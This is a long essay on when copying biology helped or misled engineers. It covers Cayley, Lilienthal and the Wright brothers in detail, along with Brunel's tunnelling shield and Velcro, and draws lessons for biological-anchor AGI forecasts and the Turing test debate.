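# When copying biology helped engineers, when it misled them, and what that implies for AGI forecasts

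## What an engineer can take from an organism

Biomimetics is the practice of solving technical problems by studying how living things solve similar ones. *What is Abstraction in Biomimetics?* (Jansen, 2024) quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, in which researchers analyse what a biological system does, abstract the result into a model, and apply the model to the technical problem. Engineers copied burrs to make the hook-and-loop fastener and lotus leaves to make self-cleaning surfaces. Aircraft designers learned from birds, and the inventors of artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, learned from the brain.

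People also use biology to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Because the human brain has long been the only clear example of general intelligence, several forecasts start from a biological quantity, such as an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. People who argue about these forecasts often cite the history of flight.

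Papers on AI disagree about the lesson of the airplane. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, argues that AI need not think like humans, since engineers dropped flapping wings and relied on aerodynamics. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which calls for more neuroscience in AI research, rejects the analogy, partly because the pioneers of aviation did study birds. Both are right about the history, because "copying birds" can mean at least four things, and the pioneers did some of them and gave up others.

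### Four kinds of borrowing

An *existence proof* is an organism's doing something, taken only as evidence that it can be done. Wilbur Wright described one in a 1909 deposition, which Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears* reproduces. People of his day used human flight as their standard example of the impossible. But insects, birds, mammals and other animals with very dissimilar bodies flew every day, so he and his brother thought it reasonable to suppose that man might fly as well. This inference requires almost no zoology beyond seeing that the animals fly, though it helps to notice how much they differ, because that shows the ability doesn't depend on one peculiar anatomy. The inference doesn't show how to do it or what resources it will take.

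A *functional principle* is a general relation that explains how an organism achieves a result and that holds for machines too. For birds the obvious example is the law of lift:

L = ½ ρ v² S C

Here L is the upward force, ρ the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow. In level flight L must equal the weight. A one-kilogram bird with a quarter of a square metre of wing, moving at 10 metres per second, needs a C of about 0.65. A one-tonne light aircraft with 16 square metres of wing, moving at 50 metres per second, needs about 0.4. The formula has no term for feathers or muscle. To get from birds to this principle, an observer must know that a spread wing holds the bird up even when it is not beating, and that the wing's curve matters. *Biological Engineering* (2025) lists the curved wing as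 the feature of bird flight on which the fixed-wing aircraft is based.

A *mechanism* is the set of parts and motions by which an organism applies a principle. Flapping is one. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1900), a letter written in May 1900 to an engineer who had published a history of flying machines, describes another. Wright thought that a buzzard tipped over by a gust recovered by twisting its wing tips, the rear edge of one going up and the other down, which rolled the bird about its long axis like a windmill. He planned to build the same twist into his glider. To do so, he had to know which part moved, in which direction, and what the movement did for the bird. He also had to weigh the twist against other things he had seen buzzards do, such as drawing in one wing. Even if he had been wrong about the buzzards, the twist would still have worked on a glider, because two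 wings at different angles to the air produce different amounts of lift whether or not any bird uses this.

An *emulation* reproduces a system's internal workings closely enough that its behaviour follows from them. An emulated pigeon would have working copies of the muscles, feathers, nerves and reflexes, and it would take off, dodge and land without its builder having designed any of those manoeuvres. Building one would take far more knowledge than building an aeroplane. More than ninety years after the first powered flight, *The Mystery of Flight* (Stewart, 1996) reported that biologists still had trouble seeing what a flapping wing does to the air. One of them, Geoff Spedding, made the air's movement visible with soap bubbles the size of a pinhead, filled with helium so that they neither rose nor sank. The airflow is only one part of what a full copy would have to get right.

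So each kind of borrowing requires more knowledge of the organism than the one before it. Manfred Drack and colleagues, whose work on biomimetics Jansen reviews, have a similar scale, in which engineering moves down from the task through the function, the working principle and the construction to the overarching system. A biomimetic project first moves up this scale, discarding details of the animal, and then back down, adding details of the machine. The four kinds of borrowing correspond roughly to the last four levels. Jansen considers it a rule of thumb at best that discarding more detail makes the result apply more widely, since a model can lose its power to explain or predict along with the detail.

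People can copy features of an organism without understanding them. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. Designers reproduce an organism's appearance without the cause behind it, or they try to transfer a trait of the whole organism without the regulatory system that makes the trait work. Engineers also often cannot make parts and materials like the organism's, as *Biological Engineering* points out. Wright made much the same point when he told Chanute that people had a better chance of matching what birds know about flying than of matching nature in "the perfection of her machinery".

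How much an engineer needs to take from an organism also depends on how closely the machine must match it. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* makes this its deeper objection to the flight analogy. Aeronautical engineers do not aim at "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers do aim at the human level or above. If aeronautical engineers wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and settle gently on a branch, they would do well to study birds closely. This is a fair point about goals, but it leaves open whether a machine can reach human abilities only by human mechanisms.

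### Design guide and forecasting yardstick

All four kinds of borrowing can inform a design. An engineer who uses biology as a *guide* reasons "build it like this", or at least "something like this can be built". A forecaster who uses it as a *yardstick* reasons "it will take about this much" of some resource, such as power or computation, and infers from that amount whether or when a machine will work. *AntLink*, a study of workflow at a car service centre, recounts a related distinction by the writer Janine Benyus, who called nature a model, a measure and a mentor. Her "measure", though, is a standard of what lasts and is sustainable, not an amount of a resource.

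In *Flying*, a letter printed in Scientific American in May 1853, "A Subscriber" proposed an early benchmark for flying machines. The subscriber asked naturalists to measure the ratio of a bird's power of propulsion to its weight. The subscriber claimed that any machine with a lower ratio "must inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air", and that knowing the figure would end many baseless projects. The proposal didn't require copying the bird's design, so the engine could burn coal and the wings could have any shape. The editor replied that one would also have to compare the food that sustains the bird's effort with whatever sustains the machine's.

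Some elementary mechanics shows how far to trust such a ratio. In level flight the power P needed equals drag D times speed v, and lift L equals weight W. Therefore:

P / W = v × (D / L)

A machine needs less power for its weight if it flies more slowly, or if its wings produce less drag for the same lift. A bird's ratio of power to weight depends on its own speed and wings, so "inevitably" was too strong. The Gossamer Condor, a pedal-powered aircraft that Paul MacCready's team flew in 1977, could fly on a cyclist's power because it had enormous wings and moved at about the pace of a bicycle. The same equation still applies to birds and aircraft, so the bird's ratio is a sensible first guess for a machine of roughly similar speed and wing quality.

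Other yardsticks have much less support. In 1888 the geologist Joseph Le Conte argued from the weight of birds that a true flying machine was impossible. His argument appeared in Popular Science, and a newspaper reprinted it as *A Flying Machine*. He wrote that no machine we could hope to devise would be half as effective as a bird of the same weight, yet natural selection, after ages of improvement, had produced no flying animal much above fifty pounds. A machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, so he concluded that it could never fly.

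Le Conte had mistaken a limit on animals for a limit on flight. The biologist Steven Vogel, in *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003), lists reasons to expect these limits to differ. Natural selection has no foresight, makes mostly small changes, rarely transfers an innovation from one lineage to another, and works with whatever materials are available. No known organism uses metal as a material, and none has a large-scale wheel and axle. Heat engines, which only humans build, can be far more efficient than muscle and produce far more power for their weight.

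A guide can fail while a yardstick holds, or the reverse, because they depend on different facts. A guide works if the borrowed feature does its job in a machine that people can build, while a yardstick works if the task largely fixes the quantity, so that any design must supply a similar amount. An inventor who abandons flapping still has to overcome drag, so the bird's power ratio remains informative. Le Conte's fifty pounds was a bad yardstick for what could fly, but its failure did not discredit the curved wing.

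Designers may not even need to measure the organism's performance. Wilbur Wright took the idea of a twisting wing from the buzzard without knowing how much power birds use. In January 1905, more than a year after his first powered flights, he was still trying to calculate that figure but lacked the definite information to finish (Wright, 1905, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*).

Anyone who bases an AGI forecast on the amount of computation in a brain has to argue separately that the task requires roughly that amount. The usefulness of networks loosely modelled on neurons doesn't confirm such a forecast, and showing that artificial networks learn differently from brains doesn't by itself refute it.

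### When copying helped and when it misled

In the cases that follow, copying *helped* if the working design kept the borrowed feature and would probably have come later without it. Copying *misled* if engineers put effort into a feature that the working design dropped. These definitions apply to individual features, so copying can both help and mislead within one technology. For some features it does neither, for example one that engineers kept but would have found just as soon on their own.

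The feature must also come from the organism. Under the ISO standard, reinforced concrete is not biomimetic, although its structure resembles that of plant stems, because builders invented it before anyone knew how the stems were structured.

The word "probably" is the hardest part of the test to apply. Even for the buzzard's twist, which Wright wrote down before he built his first full-sized glider, we cannot be sure what would have happened without the buzzards. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1910), Chanute set out their disagreement over whether the brothers had discovered wing twisting themselves or others had already proposed and tried it. He gave them "immense credit" for making it work in practice. But if others had the idea first, the Wrights might have read about it, and the birds saved them less time than the 1900 letter suggests.

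Inventors' memories are another problem. Much of what the Wrights said about their first steps comes from lawsuit testimony given ten or more years later, when the origin of the invention had become a legal question. They dated the idea for the twisting mechanism to about 20 July 1899, but their father's diary records a grandson coming to see "the flying machine" on 7 July. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but it is a reason to prefer letters and notebooks from the time, where they exist, to later recollections.

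The well-known cases are a biased sample, because people retell the successes and few write the history of a borrowing that led nowhere. *Trends in National R&D Projects on Biomimetics in South Korea* (2025) offers a rare count: about 6 per cent of the projects, or 326, reached the market, which implies a total of some 5,400. The famous products are therefore unrepresentative, but the figure does not measure how often copying helps, since a sound design can fail on cost and the count gives no comparison with ordinary engineering projects. The choice of organisms is skewed too. *Overlooked sources of inspiration in biomimetic research* (2025) found that researchers keep returning to a narrow and familiar set of species. Vogel thought engineers had much to learn from organisms, yet he judged that close imitation "has had no glorious history". A handful of well-documented cases can show the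 conditions under which a borrowed feature works, but they cannot give a success rate for copying.

### Computing terms for the forecasts

Some forecasters give dates for AGI, which is defined by what the AI can do. Others give dates for *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The two dates can differ, because a system could have that effect, for instance by speeding up scientific research, while remaining worse than people at some kinds of work.

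Computation is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a computer, such as one addition or one multiplication. This amount is easy to confuse in print with *FLOP/s*, the number of such steps per second. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

The difference matters because AI developers use computation in two stages. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *training*, the developers' computers process data and repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model performs well. The *training compute* is the total number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP. *Running* the model means using the finished numbers to produce answers, and the computation this needs is usually measured in FLOP/s, the rate the computer must sustain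 to answer at a useful speed.

Hardware that can run a model may be far too slow to train it. If training takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the computer just described would need about 32 years, while a thousand of them working together with no loss of efficiency would need twelve days.

Some forecasters use both kinds of number as *biological anchors*, quantities from biology that serve as guesses at what AGI will require. They compare the brain's estimated operations per second with the computation needed to run an AI, and the computation in a human childhood, or in all of evolution, with the computation needed to train one.

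## Flight: why flapping failed and what birds did teach

A bird uses the same wingbeat to stay up, move forward and keep level. Suppose a bird is flying at 10 metres per second while part of its wing moves downward at 3. That part meets the air from ahead and slightly below. Lift acts at right angles to the oncoming air, so it leans forward by about 17 degrees, and a lift of 10 newtons provides 9.6 newtons upward and 2.9 forward. On the upstroke the force leans backward, and the bird has to twist or partly fold its wing to avoid losing the speed it has just gained. The tip moves faster than the root, so the best angle varies along the wing, and it also changes during the beat. The bird can roll by beating one wing differently from the other, but this also changes its lift and thrust.

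Anyone who copies this motion has to get all of it right at once. If a flapping machine stays on the ground, the builder can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the angle of the wings, the speed of the beat, the upstroke or the engine. Watching birds helps less than one might hope, because much of flying is balancing, and birds do it so well that observers don't notice. Wilbur Wright (1901) said in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, that people who merely watch a bird suppose it has nothing to think of but flapping, although flapping is a very small part of its mental work.

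### Cayley divides the problem

Sir George Cayley avoided the difficulty by treating lift and thrust as separate problems. In 1799 he engraved a flying machine on a small silver disc, now in the Science Museum in London. *Sir George Cayley* (Ackroyd, 2011) describes a machine with a fixed sail for lift, a set of flappers worked by the pilot for thrust, and a cross-shaped rudder for steering. On the back of the disc, Cayley drew a triangle of forces. He assumed that air pushes at right angles to a tilted surface, and he split that push into an upward part, which carries the weight, and a backward part, which the flappers must overcome.

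The fixed wing came from birds. Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation*, a paper of 1809, began with large birds that reach full speed, spread their wings and skim along for some time without beating them. A skimming bird gets lift from its wings and no thrust, so an observer can think about lift alone. Cayley could then reduce the whole problem to one task, which was to drive a surface against the air with enough power for it to carry a given load. Nothing in this requires the surface to move up and down, or the power to come from muscle. He thought the idea of strapping wings to a man's arms ridiculous in any case. A bird's breast muscles supply over two-thirds of its muscular strength, he wrote, while the muscles a man could use for flapping are perhaps a tenth of his whole mass. (He was comparing a share of strength with a share of mass, but the contrast is real.)

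Once Cayley had isolated lift, he could measure it. In 1804 he fixed a flat paper surface, one foot square, to a long arm, spun the arm with a weight that fell down the stairwell of his house, and recorded the lift at angles from 3 to 18 degrees. A theory derived from Newton's work predicted that the push on a tilted surface would vary with the square of the sine of its angle, but Cayley's results varied more nearly with the sine itself. The difference matters for wings because they work at shallow angles, where halving the angle halves the lift under the sine rule but cuts it to a quarter under the sine-squared rule. In his paper, Cayley also cited French experiments in which a surface at 6 degrees met four-tenths of the resistance it met face-on, compared with about a hundredth under the old theory.

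Ackroyd suspects that the French experimenters had towed model barges through water, so their figure didn't apply to wings. Cayley had a better check. He had weighed and measured many birds, and found that a rook carries about one pound per square foot of wing and skims at about 34.5 feet per second. From this he derived the design rule that, at an angle of 6 degrees and a speed of about 35 feet per second, each square foot of curved wing would carry a pound. A machine weighing 200 pounds with its pilot would then need 200 square feet of wing and, by the triangle of forces, a forward pull of 200 × tan 6°, or about 21 pounds. According to Ackroyd, the lift in this rule is realistic for a modern, moderately curved wing with a bird's proportions. It is more than three times what Cayley had measured on his flat plate. The rook was a good guide because the machine he had in mind would fly at the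 rook's speed, on a similar wing, with the same load per square foot.

Cayley also suspected that the curve of a bird's wing increased its lift. He noticed that a concave wing still supports a bird when it seems to lie parallel to the bird's path, where a flat plate would give no lift. In 1808, after shooting and examining a heron, he wrote that a more concave wing gives more support, up to a point, and that slow flight needs a long, thin wing. One of his gliders, from 1809, had 300 square feet of surface and sailed down a hill without a pilot. When a person ran forward with it, it sometimes lifted him and carried him several yards.

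Separating lift from thrust freed Cayley from flapping for lift, but he kept flapping for thrust. History of Information, a reference site that draws on the historian Gibbs-Smith, is therefore only partly right to credit the separation with freeing him from the centuries-old preoccupation with flapping machines. Ackroyd notes that Cayley sketched a flapping machine as late as 1808 and devoted much of the rest of his published paper to flapper systems that led nowhere. Surprisingly, he largely ignored the propeller in his aeroplane designs, although he had a working one in his first flying toy, built around 1796, which climbed to the ceiling on two small rotors of feathers stuck into corks.

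### Lilienthal's measurements and glides

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, followed birds more closely than Cayley had. *From Lilienthal to the Wrights* (Lukasch, 2003) recounts that he and his brother Gustav studied the white stork all their lives and measured the forces of air on artificial wings, mainly in 1874 and 1888. Lilienthal published the results in 1889 in *Bird Flight as the Basis of Aviation*. He separated the force on a wing into lift and drag and plotted them in a kind of diagram that engineers still use. His main finding was that a gently curved wing works better than a flat one.

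Curved wings work better than flat ones because of the direction of the force. Air pushes on a flat plate at right angles to the surface, so a plate at a given angle always has the same drag for each pound of lift. Lilienthal found that on a curved surface the push leans forward of the perpendicular, which gives more lift and less drag. Other investigators doubted both his figures and the effect itself. Wilbur Wright tested it with the 1901 glider, which he and his brother Orville held in the wind at an angle of 13 degrees while it supported 108 pounds. A push at right angles would have produced more than 24 pounds of drag from the wings alone, but the measured drag was 23 pounds, including that of the frame. This independent test supported Lilienthal's finding about curved wings, though the Wrights' exact figures differed from his.

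Between 1891 and 1896 Lilienthal made more than 2,000 glides from hillsides, steering by swinging his body. They added up to about five hours in the air, or nine seconds each. Wilbur Wright thought these glides were probably the greatest contribution anyone had made to solving flight, because they proved that a person could practise in the air. But he thought five hours was far too little practice. He said nobody would consider it safe to ride a bicycle through a crowded city street after five hours of riding, spread over five years in bits of ten seconds. Lilienthal died in August 1896 after he lost control in a strong thermal, a column of rising warm air, and crashed.

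Lilienthal still intended to drive his machines by flapping. In 1893 he began building one with flapping wings and a carbonic-acid engine, and a photograph from 1894 shows another. Lukasch counts propulsion as one of two problems Lilienthal left unsolved, the other being control. By the definitions used earlier, copying birds helped him with the curve of the wing and misled him about thrust. It is harder to judge how much flapping set him back, because he made his great advances on wings that didn't flap, and his death resulted from weak control, not his choice of propulsion.

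### The lift equation and an inherited error

The Wrights began with the published figures. To decide how large a wing they needed, they used an equation that NASA writes as:

L = k × V² × A × c

L is the lift in pounds, V is the speed of the air past the wing in miles per hour, and A is the wing's area in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, k, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air face-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, c, is the wing's lift divided by the force on a face-on plate of the same area at the same speed. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The modern equation given earlier uses half the density of the air in place of k, so its lift coefficients are on a different scale.

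For their glider of 1901, the Wrights wanted enough lift to fly it as a kite with a man aboard in a wind of 17 miles per hour. It had 308 square feet of wing. Lilienthal's table gave c = 0.545 at an angle of 3 degrees, and the accepted value of k was 0.005. Since 17² is 289:

L = 0.005 × 289 × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The glider and its pilot weighed 240 pounds, so on paper the wing was just large enough. The brothers later concluded that k was nearer 0.0033. With that value:

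L = 0.0033 × 289 × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 160 pounds

The inherited coefficient alone therefore overstated the lift by about half, but the glider produced much less lift than even the corrected figure of 160 pounds. Wilbur Wright found that a 17-mile-an-hour wind would not hold up even the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds, and he put the true lift at barely a third of the calculated amount, or about 80 pounds.

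He suspected several other causes. He thought their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, and his own recent tests indicated that Lilienthal's value for c, 0.545, was nearly 50 per cent too high. A true wind of 14.8 miles per hour would reduce the 160 pounds to about 121, and correcting c would reduce that to about 81. The agreement is closer than such rough corrections justify, especially as he also suspected that the upper and lower wings interfered with each other. But the calculation shows how a few moderate errors, multiplied together, could account for a two-thirds shortfall in lift.

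Better values of k had long been available. Cayley reported in 1809 that a square foot met one pound of resistance at about 23.6 feet per second, which gives a k of 0.0039. The figure he quoted from John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer, gives 0.0049. NASA reports that published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, and its own calculation gives 0.00327. The force was hard to measure because air flows unsteadily past a flat plate. Lilienthal and the Wrights both used the high value, and whether they copied birds would have made no difference to this error.

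The brothers also learned that a wing had to be curved by the right amount. In 1900 the depth of the curve was about 1/22 of the wing's width from front to back. In 1901 they deepened it to 1/12 to match Lilienthal's table, and the glider became hard to control. On a curved wing, the centre of pressure, the point where the lift effectively acts, moves forward as the angle between the wing and the wind shrinks, but below a certain angle it moves rapidly back. The brothers tied the ribs down to make the wing flatter, and they could control the glider again.

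### What the wind tunnel corrected

Back in Dayton, the Wrights first ran a simple test on a freely turning wheel, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Lift from a small curved wing pushed the wheel one way, and drag pushed it the other. The two should have balanced at an angle taken from Lilienthal's tables, but the wheel turned in the direction of the drag. Either the tables or the Smeaton coefficient was wrong. The device was too crude to show by how much, so the brothers built a wind tunnel.

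In the tunnel they used a balance that compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate of equal area. The ratio of the two forces is c, so they could measure c without knowing k or the exact airspeed. The Wrights report in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they tabulated nearly 50 surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees, which comes to about 900 measurements.

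In one seemingly absurd result, a square plate gave more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, which contradicted all the earlier measurements. To check it, the brothers built a weather vane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If their table was right, the vane would be unstable when it pointed straight into the wind, and would swing until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. When they tested it, the vane did swing to those angles.

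The tunnel tests also showed that Lilienthal was partly right. According to NASA, his figures were correct for the wings he had used, which were rather short and elliptical. The Wrights had applied them to long, narrow, rectangular wings. They used the new tables to design their 1902 glider. That autumn they made nearly 1,000 glides with it, several of them longer than 600 feet.

The tables also helped the Wrights replace flapping with a propeller. They reasoned that a screw propeller is a wing travelling in a spiral, so they could use the same measurements to design one. Working out the theory took several months of argument. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. In a 1919 letter published by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville Wright said that this laboratory work was really what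 made the first powered machine possible. The brothers also needed an engine light enough for its power, and later writers have treated that power-to-weight ratio as the key variable.

### Where the twisting wing came from

The Wrights balanced their aircraft with the twist described earlier, which they called wing warping. The best evidence that the idea came from birds is Wilbur's letter to Chanute of 13 May 1900. In it he describes how the buzzard rights itself, and he argues against Lilienthal's method of shifting weight because he had watched birds enough to be convinced that they had "more positive and energetic methods of regaining equilibrium". He wrote this years before there was any patent to defend, and he was asking Chanute for criticism, so we can be fairly sure he believed that buzzards twist their wing tips and connected this with his glider. We can't tell from the letter whether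 the observation or the design came first. Wilbur mentions that he had already tried the apparatus at a size of about fifteen square feet, so he may well have noticed the twist in birds only after building it into a wing.

He did keep checking his observations. In May he thought that birds also balance by drawing in one wing, but in his diary notes from that September, *Observations on Soaring* (Wright, 1900), he recorded that they did not seem to draw in one more than the other. He also compared buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, with hawks and eagles, which hold them level, and reported that buzzards have more trouble balancing in strong winds. Many earlier builders had used a V because it tends to right a machine in calm air, but the Wrights rejected it. They had designed their first glider before the September trip, though, so the hawks may only have confirmed a decision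 they had already made.

The story of the bicycle-tube box is about a different step, working out how to build the twist. In *The Critical Twist*, Callander (1989) writes that a customer came to the Wrights' shop for an inner tube, and that Wilbur took one out of its pasteboard box, idly twisted the box while they chatted, and realised he was producing the kind of torsion he wanted. In this story, he already wanted the torsion and learned from the box how to build it, because the upper and lower wings of a biplane can twist like opposite sides of a box and still stay stiff along their length. Wilbur's letter advising Chanute to make a square cardboard tube and see the effect for himself gives the story some support. Callander isn't reliable on every detail, since he dates the kite that tested the idea to 1898, while the brothers dated the idea itself to July 1899.

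Orville, however, later said he could think of nothing original that the brothers had learned from watching birds. He said that learning the secret of flight from them was "a good deal like learning the secret of magic from a magician", because once you know the trick, you notice things you missed before. Orville was there, so his view counts for a lot. But Callander dates the remark only to "years later", and by then the brothers had spent a long time in court defending the originality of wing warping. Faulty memory and self-interest could both have led him to play down outside sources. His denial is therefore better evidence of how he came to see the invention than of what Wilbur was thinking in 1899.

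Whatever its value as testimony, the magician remark makes a good point about observation in general. Wilbur partly agreed with it. In the 1901 lecture, he compared learning to fly with learning to ride a difficult horse. He said that sitting on the fence and watching the birds is fine for someone who wants perfect safety, but that anyone who really wants to learn must get on the machine.

In their joint article, the Wrights describe warping without crediting birds. They argue that a pilot can shift only a limited weight a short distance, while the force of a gust grows with wing area, so a large machine needs controls that also draw their force from the wind. This reasoning is sound, and it suggests that the Wrights could have arrived at warping without the buzzards. The omission doesn't rule out birds as the source, however, because inventors often explain why a device works without saying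 how they thought of it.

Books are another possible source. Wilbur had read *Animal Mechanism* by the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey several times, and Callander notes that Marey described the action of birds' wings. The French inventor Louis-Pierre Mouillard had also patented a movable wing tip in 1897, and Chanute thought he had told the Wrights about it. An American court later found that Mouillard's device turned down one tip at a time to steer the machine, and would have upset its balance rather than restored it.

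Later commentary should not count as extra evidence. The Shapell Manuscript Foundation, introducing Orville's 1919 letter, says that watching birds change the angle of their wingtips was crucial to the brothers' success. In the letter, Orville wrote only that they had watched soaring birds every day at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, and that attempts to imitate this soaring had not been very successful.

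Birds probably helped convince Wilbur to balance a machine with air instead of body weight, and the box gave him a way to do it. I base this on his letter because it was written closest to the event. The evidence that the curved wing came from birds is much stronger, since Cayley and Lilienthal both took it from them and said so at the time.

The twist also caused a problem in free flight. The wing with the larger angle met more drag and slowed down, so the glider swung the wrong way. A fixed fin at the back made the machine dangerous. The Wrights solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the twist, a solution they hadn't learned from birds. Wilbur had written in his notes on soaring that birds seem to use the tail as a rudder very little.

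Engineers also replaced wing twisting. In 1904 Robert Esnault-Pelterie, a French experimenter, tried to copy a Wright glider, decided that twisting would weaken the wings, and put small separate surfaces on rigid wings instead. These became known as ailerons, and modern airliners have them. Like twisting, they work by making one side lift more than the other.

### What AI researchers made of the story

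In the 1990s several AI researchers used this history to argue against the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as an "imitation game". In its usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that the test had become a bad goal for the field. They wrote that a version for flight would require a machine whose flying nobody could tell from a bird's. They accepted that early builders had been sensible to copy beaks and feathers when they had no idea which parts mattered. But they thought progress came only when engineers stopped imitating nature, set functional goals and pursued them by any means that worked. In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), Whitby called the direct imitation of natural flight "relatively fruitless" and wanted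 a theory of intelligence that refers to neither humans nor machines, just as aerodynamics refers to neither birds nor aeroplanes.

Much of this fits the historical record. Engineers did drop flapping, and Cayley's decision to separate lift from thrust is the kind of functional thinking Hayes and Ford recommend. They are also right that the Wrights separated the problems. Wilbur divided the subject into wings, power and control in his lecture. The brothers' wind tunnel work supports Whitby's view that they succeeded because they experimented more carefully than their rivals.

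Engineers got the idea of the airfoil from birds. Cayley wrote in 1809 that the flight of birds proves the lifting power of a concave wing, and Lilienthal spent over twenty years turning the same observation into measurements. Hayes and Ford are therefore wrong that the idea "was not discovered in nature". They argue that a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it, and they could fairly add that the curves in Lilienthal's tables were simple shapes, not tracings of a stork's wing. But simplifying a feature of an organism and then measuring it is still borrowing from the organism. In the terms used earlier, the pioneers abandoned a mechanism, flapping, and kept a functional principle, the lift of a concave wing.

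Whitby is more careful about the history and mentions Lilienthal's study of birds, but he says that we understand bird flight because of aerodynamics "and not the reverse". His example is a glider pilot who climbed on a thermal in 1928, when many biologists believed that soaring birds rose because the sun heated the air inside their hollow bones. But the Wrights had explained soaring earlier, and for them knowledge went both ways between birds and gliders. Wilbur told an audience in 1901 that a rising current of air almost certainly held up soaring birds, and that pilots could use it too. He and Orville had studied the birds and felt the same lift on their own glider, which sank at nearly 6 feet per second in still air and at less than 2 in a wind blowing up a steep hill.

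The analogy also compares a method with a goal. The Turing test sets the goal of passing for a person in conversation and lets builders use any mechanism. Flapping is a method, and the people who tried it need not have wanted to pass for birds. Cayley planned to carry families and their goods at 20 to 100 miles per hour, and he chose flappers for propulsion. The failure of flapping is therefore poor evidence about whether the Turing test is a good goal.

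A better objection, made in both papers, is that the test gives no credit for partial success. A nine-second glide would have failed any test that required passing for a bird. Lilienthal made two thousand such glides, and the Wrights could measure how far each of their own wings fell short and then change its shape.

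## Tunnels, fasteners, legs and fertiliser: when a copied mechanism transfers

Early aircraft builders were wrong to copy flapping, even though it works well in birds. Engineers have had more success copying other mechanisms, sometimes keeping the organism's parts almost unchanged and sometimes keeping only their arrangement. In two of the five cases below, the mechanism clearly failed to transfer, though one of those failures did no harm.

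### The tunnelling shield and the shipworm

Miners in soft ground used to hold up the roof with timber frames, which always left some earth bare while they set the next one. Under a river, wet soil could pour through the gap. A small trial tunnel under the Thames at Rotherhithe had come within 130 feet of the far shore when the river broke in a second time and the builders gave up. In 1825 the engineer Marc Isambard Brunel began a much larger tunnel there behind an iron shield. Robert Vogel (1966) explains how the shield worked in *Tunnel Engineering*, a history written for the Smithsonian.

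The shield stood against the earth at the end of the tunnel. It had twelve upright frames, each with room for three miners, one above another. Small boards covered the earth in front of them. A miner removed one board, dug out about six inches, put the board back against the newly exposed earth and went on to the next. Once the miners had cleared the whole height of a frame, they screwed it forward, pushing against the finished brickwork behind. Bricklayers then extended the lining.

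The shipworm is a clam with a long soft body and a small shell at its head, which it uses to rasp a burrow through submerged timber. It lines the burrow behind the shell with a hard, chalky coating. Brunel's shield resembles this arrangement. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Epic Struggle to Tunnel Under the Thames*, Brunel examined infested wood through a magnifying glass and realised that he could tunnel in the same way.

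Other accounts are more careful. Cartwright (2023), in *Tunnelling Shield*, calls the story a tradition, and the Brunel Museum's *Working at the Face* describes it only as "often suggested", though it adds that Brunel saw shipworm damage at Chatham Dockyard. The story is old, since the Conchological Society's *Ship-worm inspires Brunel* quotes it from a book first published in 1876, but that was 27 years after Brunel died.

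Brunel made a different comparison in his prospectus, *A New Plan of Tunnelling*, which The National Archives date to 1824. He likened each miner to a workman cutting a recess in a wall, and presented the shield as a way of doing on a large scale what miners already did on a small one when they met quicksand. He didn't mention shipworms. That counts against the shipworm story but doesn't disprove it, because he had already patented a shield in 1818 and was now writing for investors, who may have found a comparison with miners more reassuring.

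Even if the story is true, Brunel borrowed rather little of the shipworm's mechanism. A shipworm uses its shell to cut through wood, which holds itself up, so the burrow is in no danger of caving in. Brunel's shield cut nothing and served only to prevent a collapse. The two share an arrangement in which a hard front protects a soft digger, with a permanent lining close behind.

The shield worked, but far more slowly than Brunel had hoped. He had planned to dig up to 3 feet a day and finish in two or three years. The tunnel advanced 14 feet in its best week, the river flooded it five times, and the job took eighteen years, including a seven-year suspension for lack of money. In 1869 James Greathead drove the next tunnel under the Thames, the Tower Subway, in about eleven months. It cost $100,000 against $3 million for Brunel's, but it was only 8 feet across. Per cubic foot of earth removed,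 Brunel's tunnel cost nearly twice as much. Greathead used a one-piece round shield and an iron lining, and he dug deeper, through firm clay that kept the water out.

By the earlier test, copying helped here only if the story is true and Brunel would otherwise have taken longer to think of the shield. Engineers certainly kept the arrangement, but the evidence that it came from a shipworm is weak.

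### Burrs and hook-and-loop tape

The hook-and-loop fastener has a much simpler history. In the usual account, given in The Engineer's *Copy cat*, a Swiss engineer (George de Mestral) noticed burrs stuck in his dog's fur. Vincent (2007), in *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world?*, calls the product, Velcro, the archetype of biomimetics. A burdock burr is a seed head surrounded by stiff spines that end in tiny hooks, which catch in the fur of passing animals. No hook has to line up with any particular hair, because there are so many of both.

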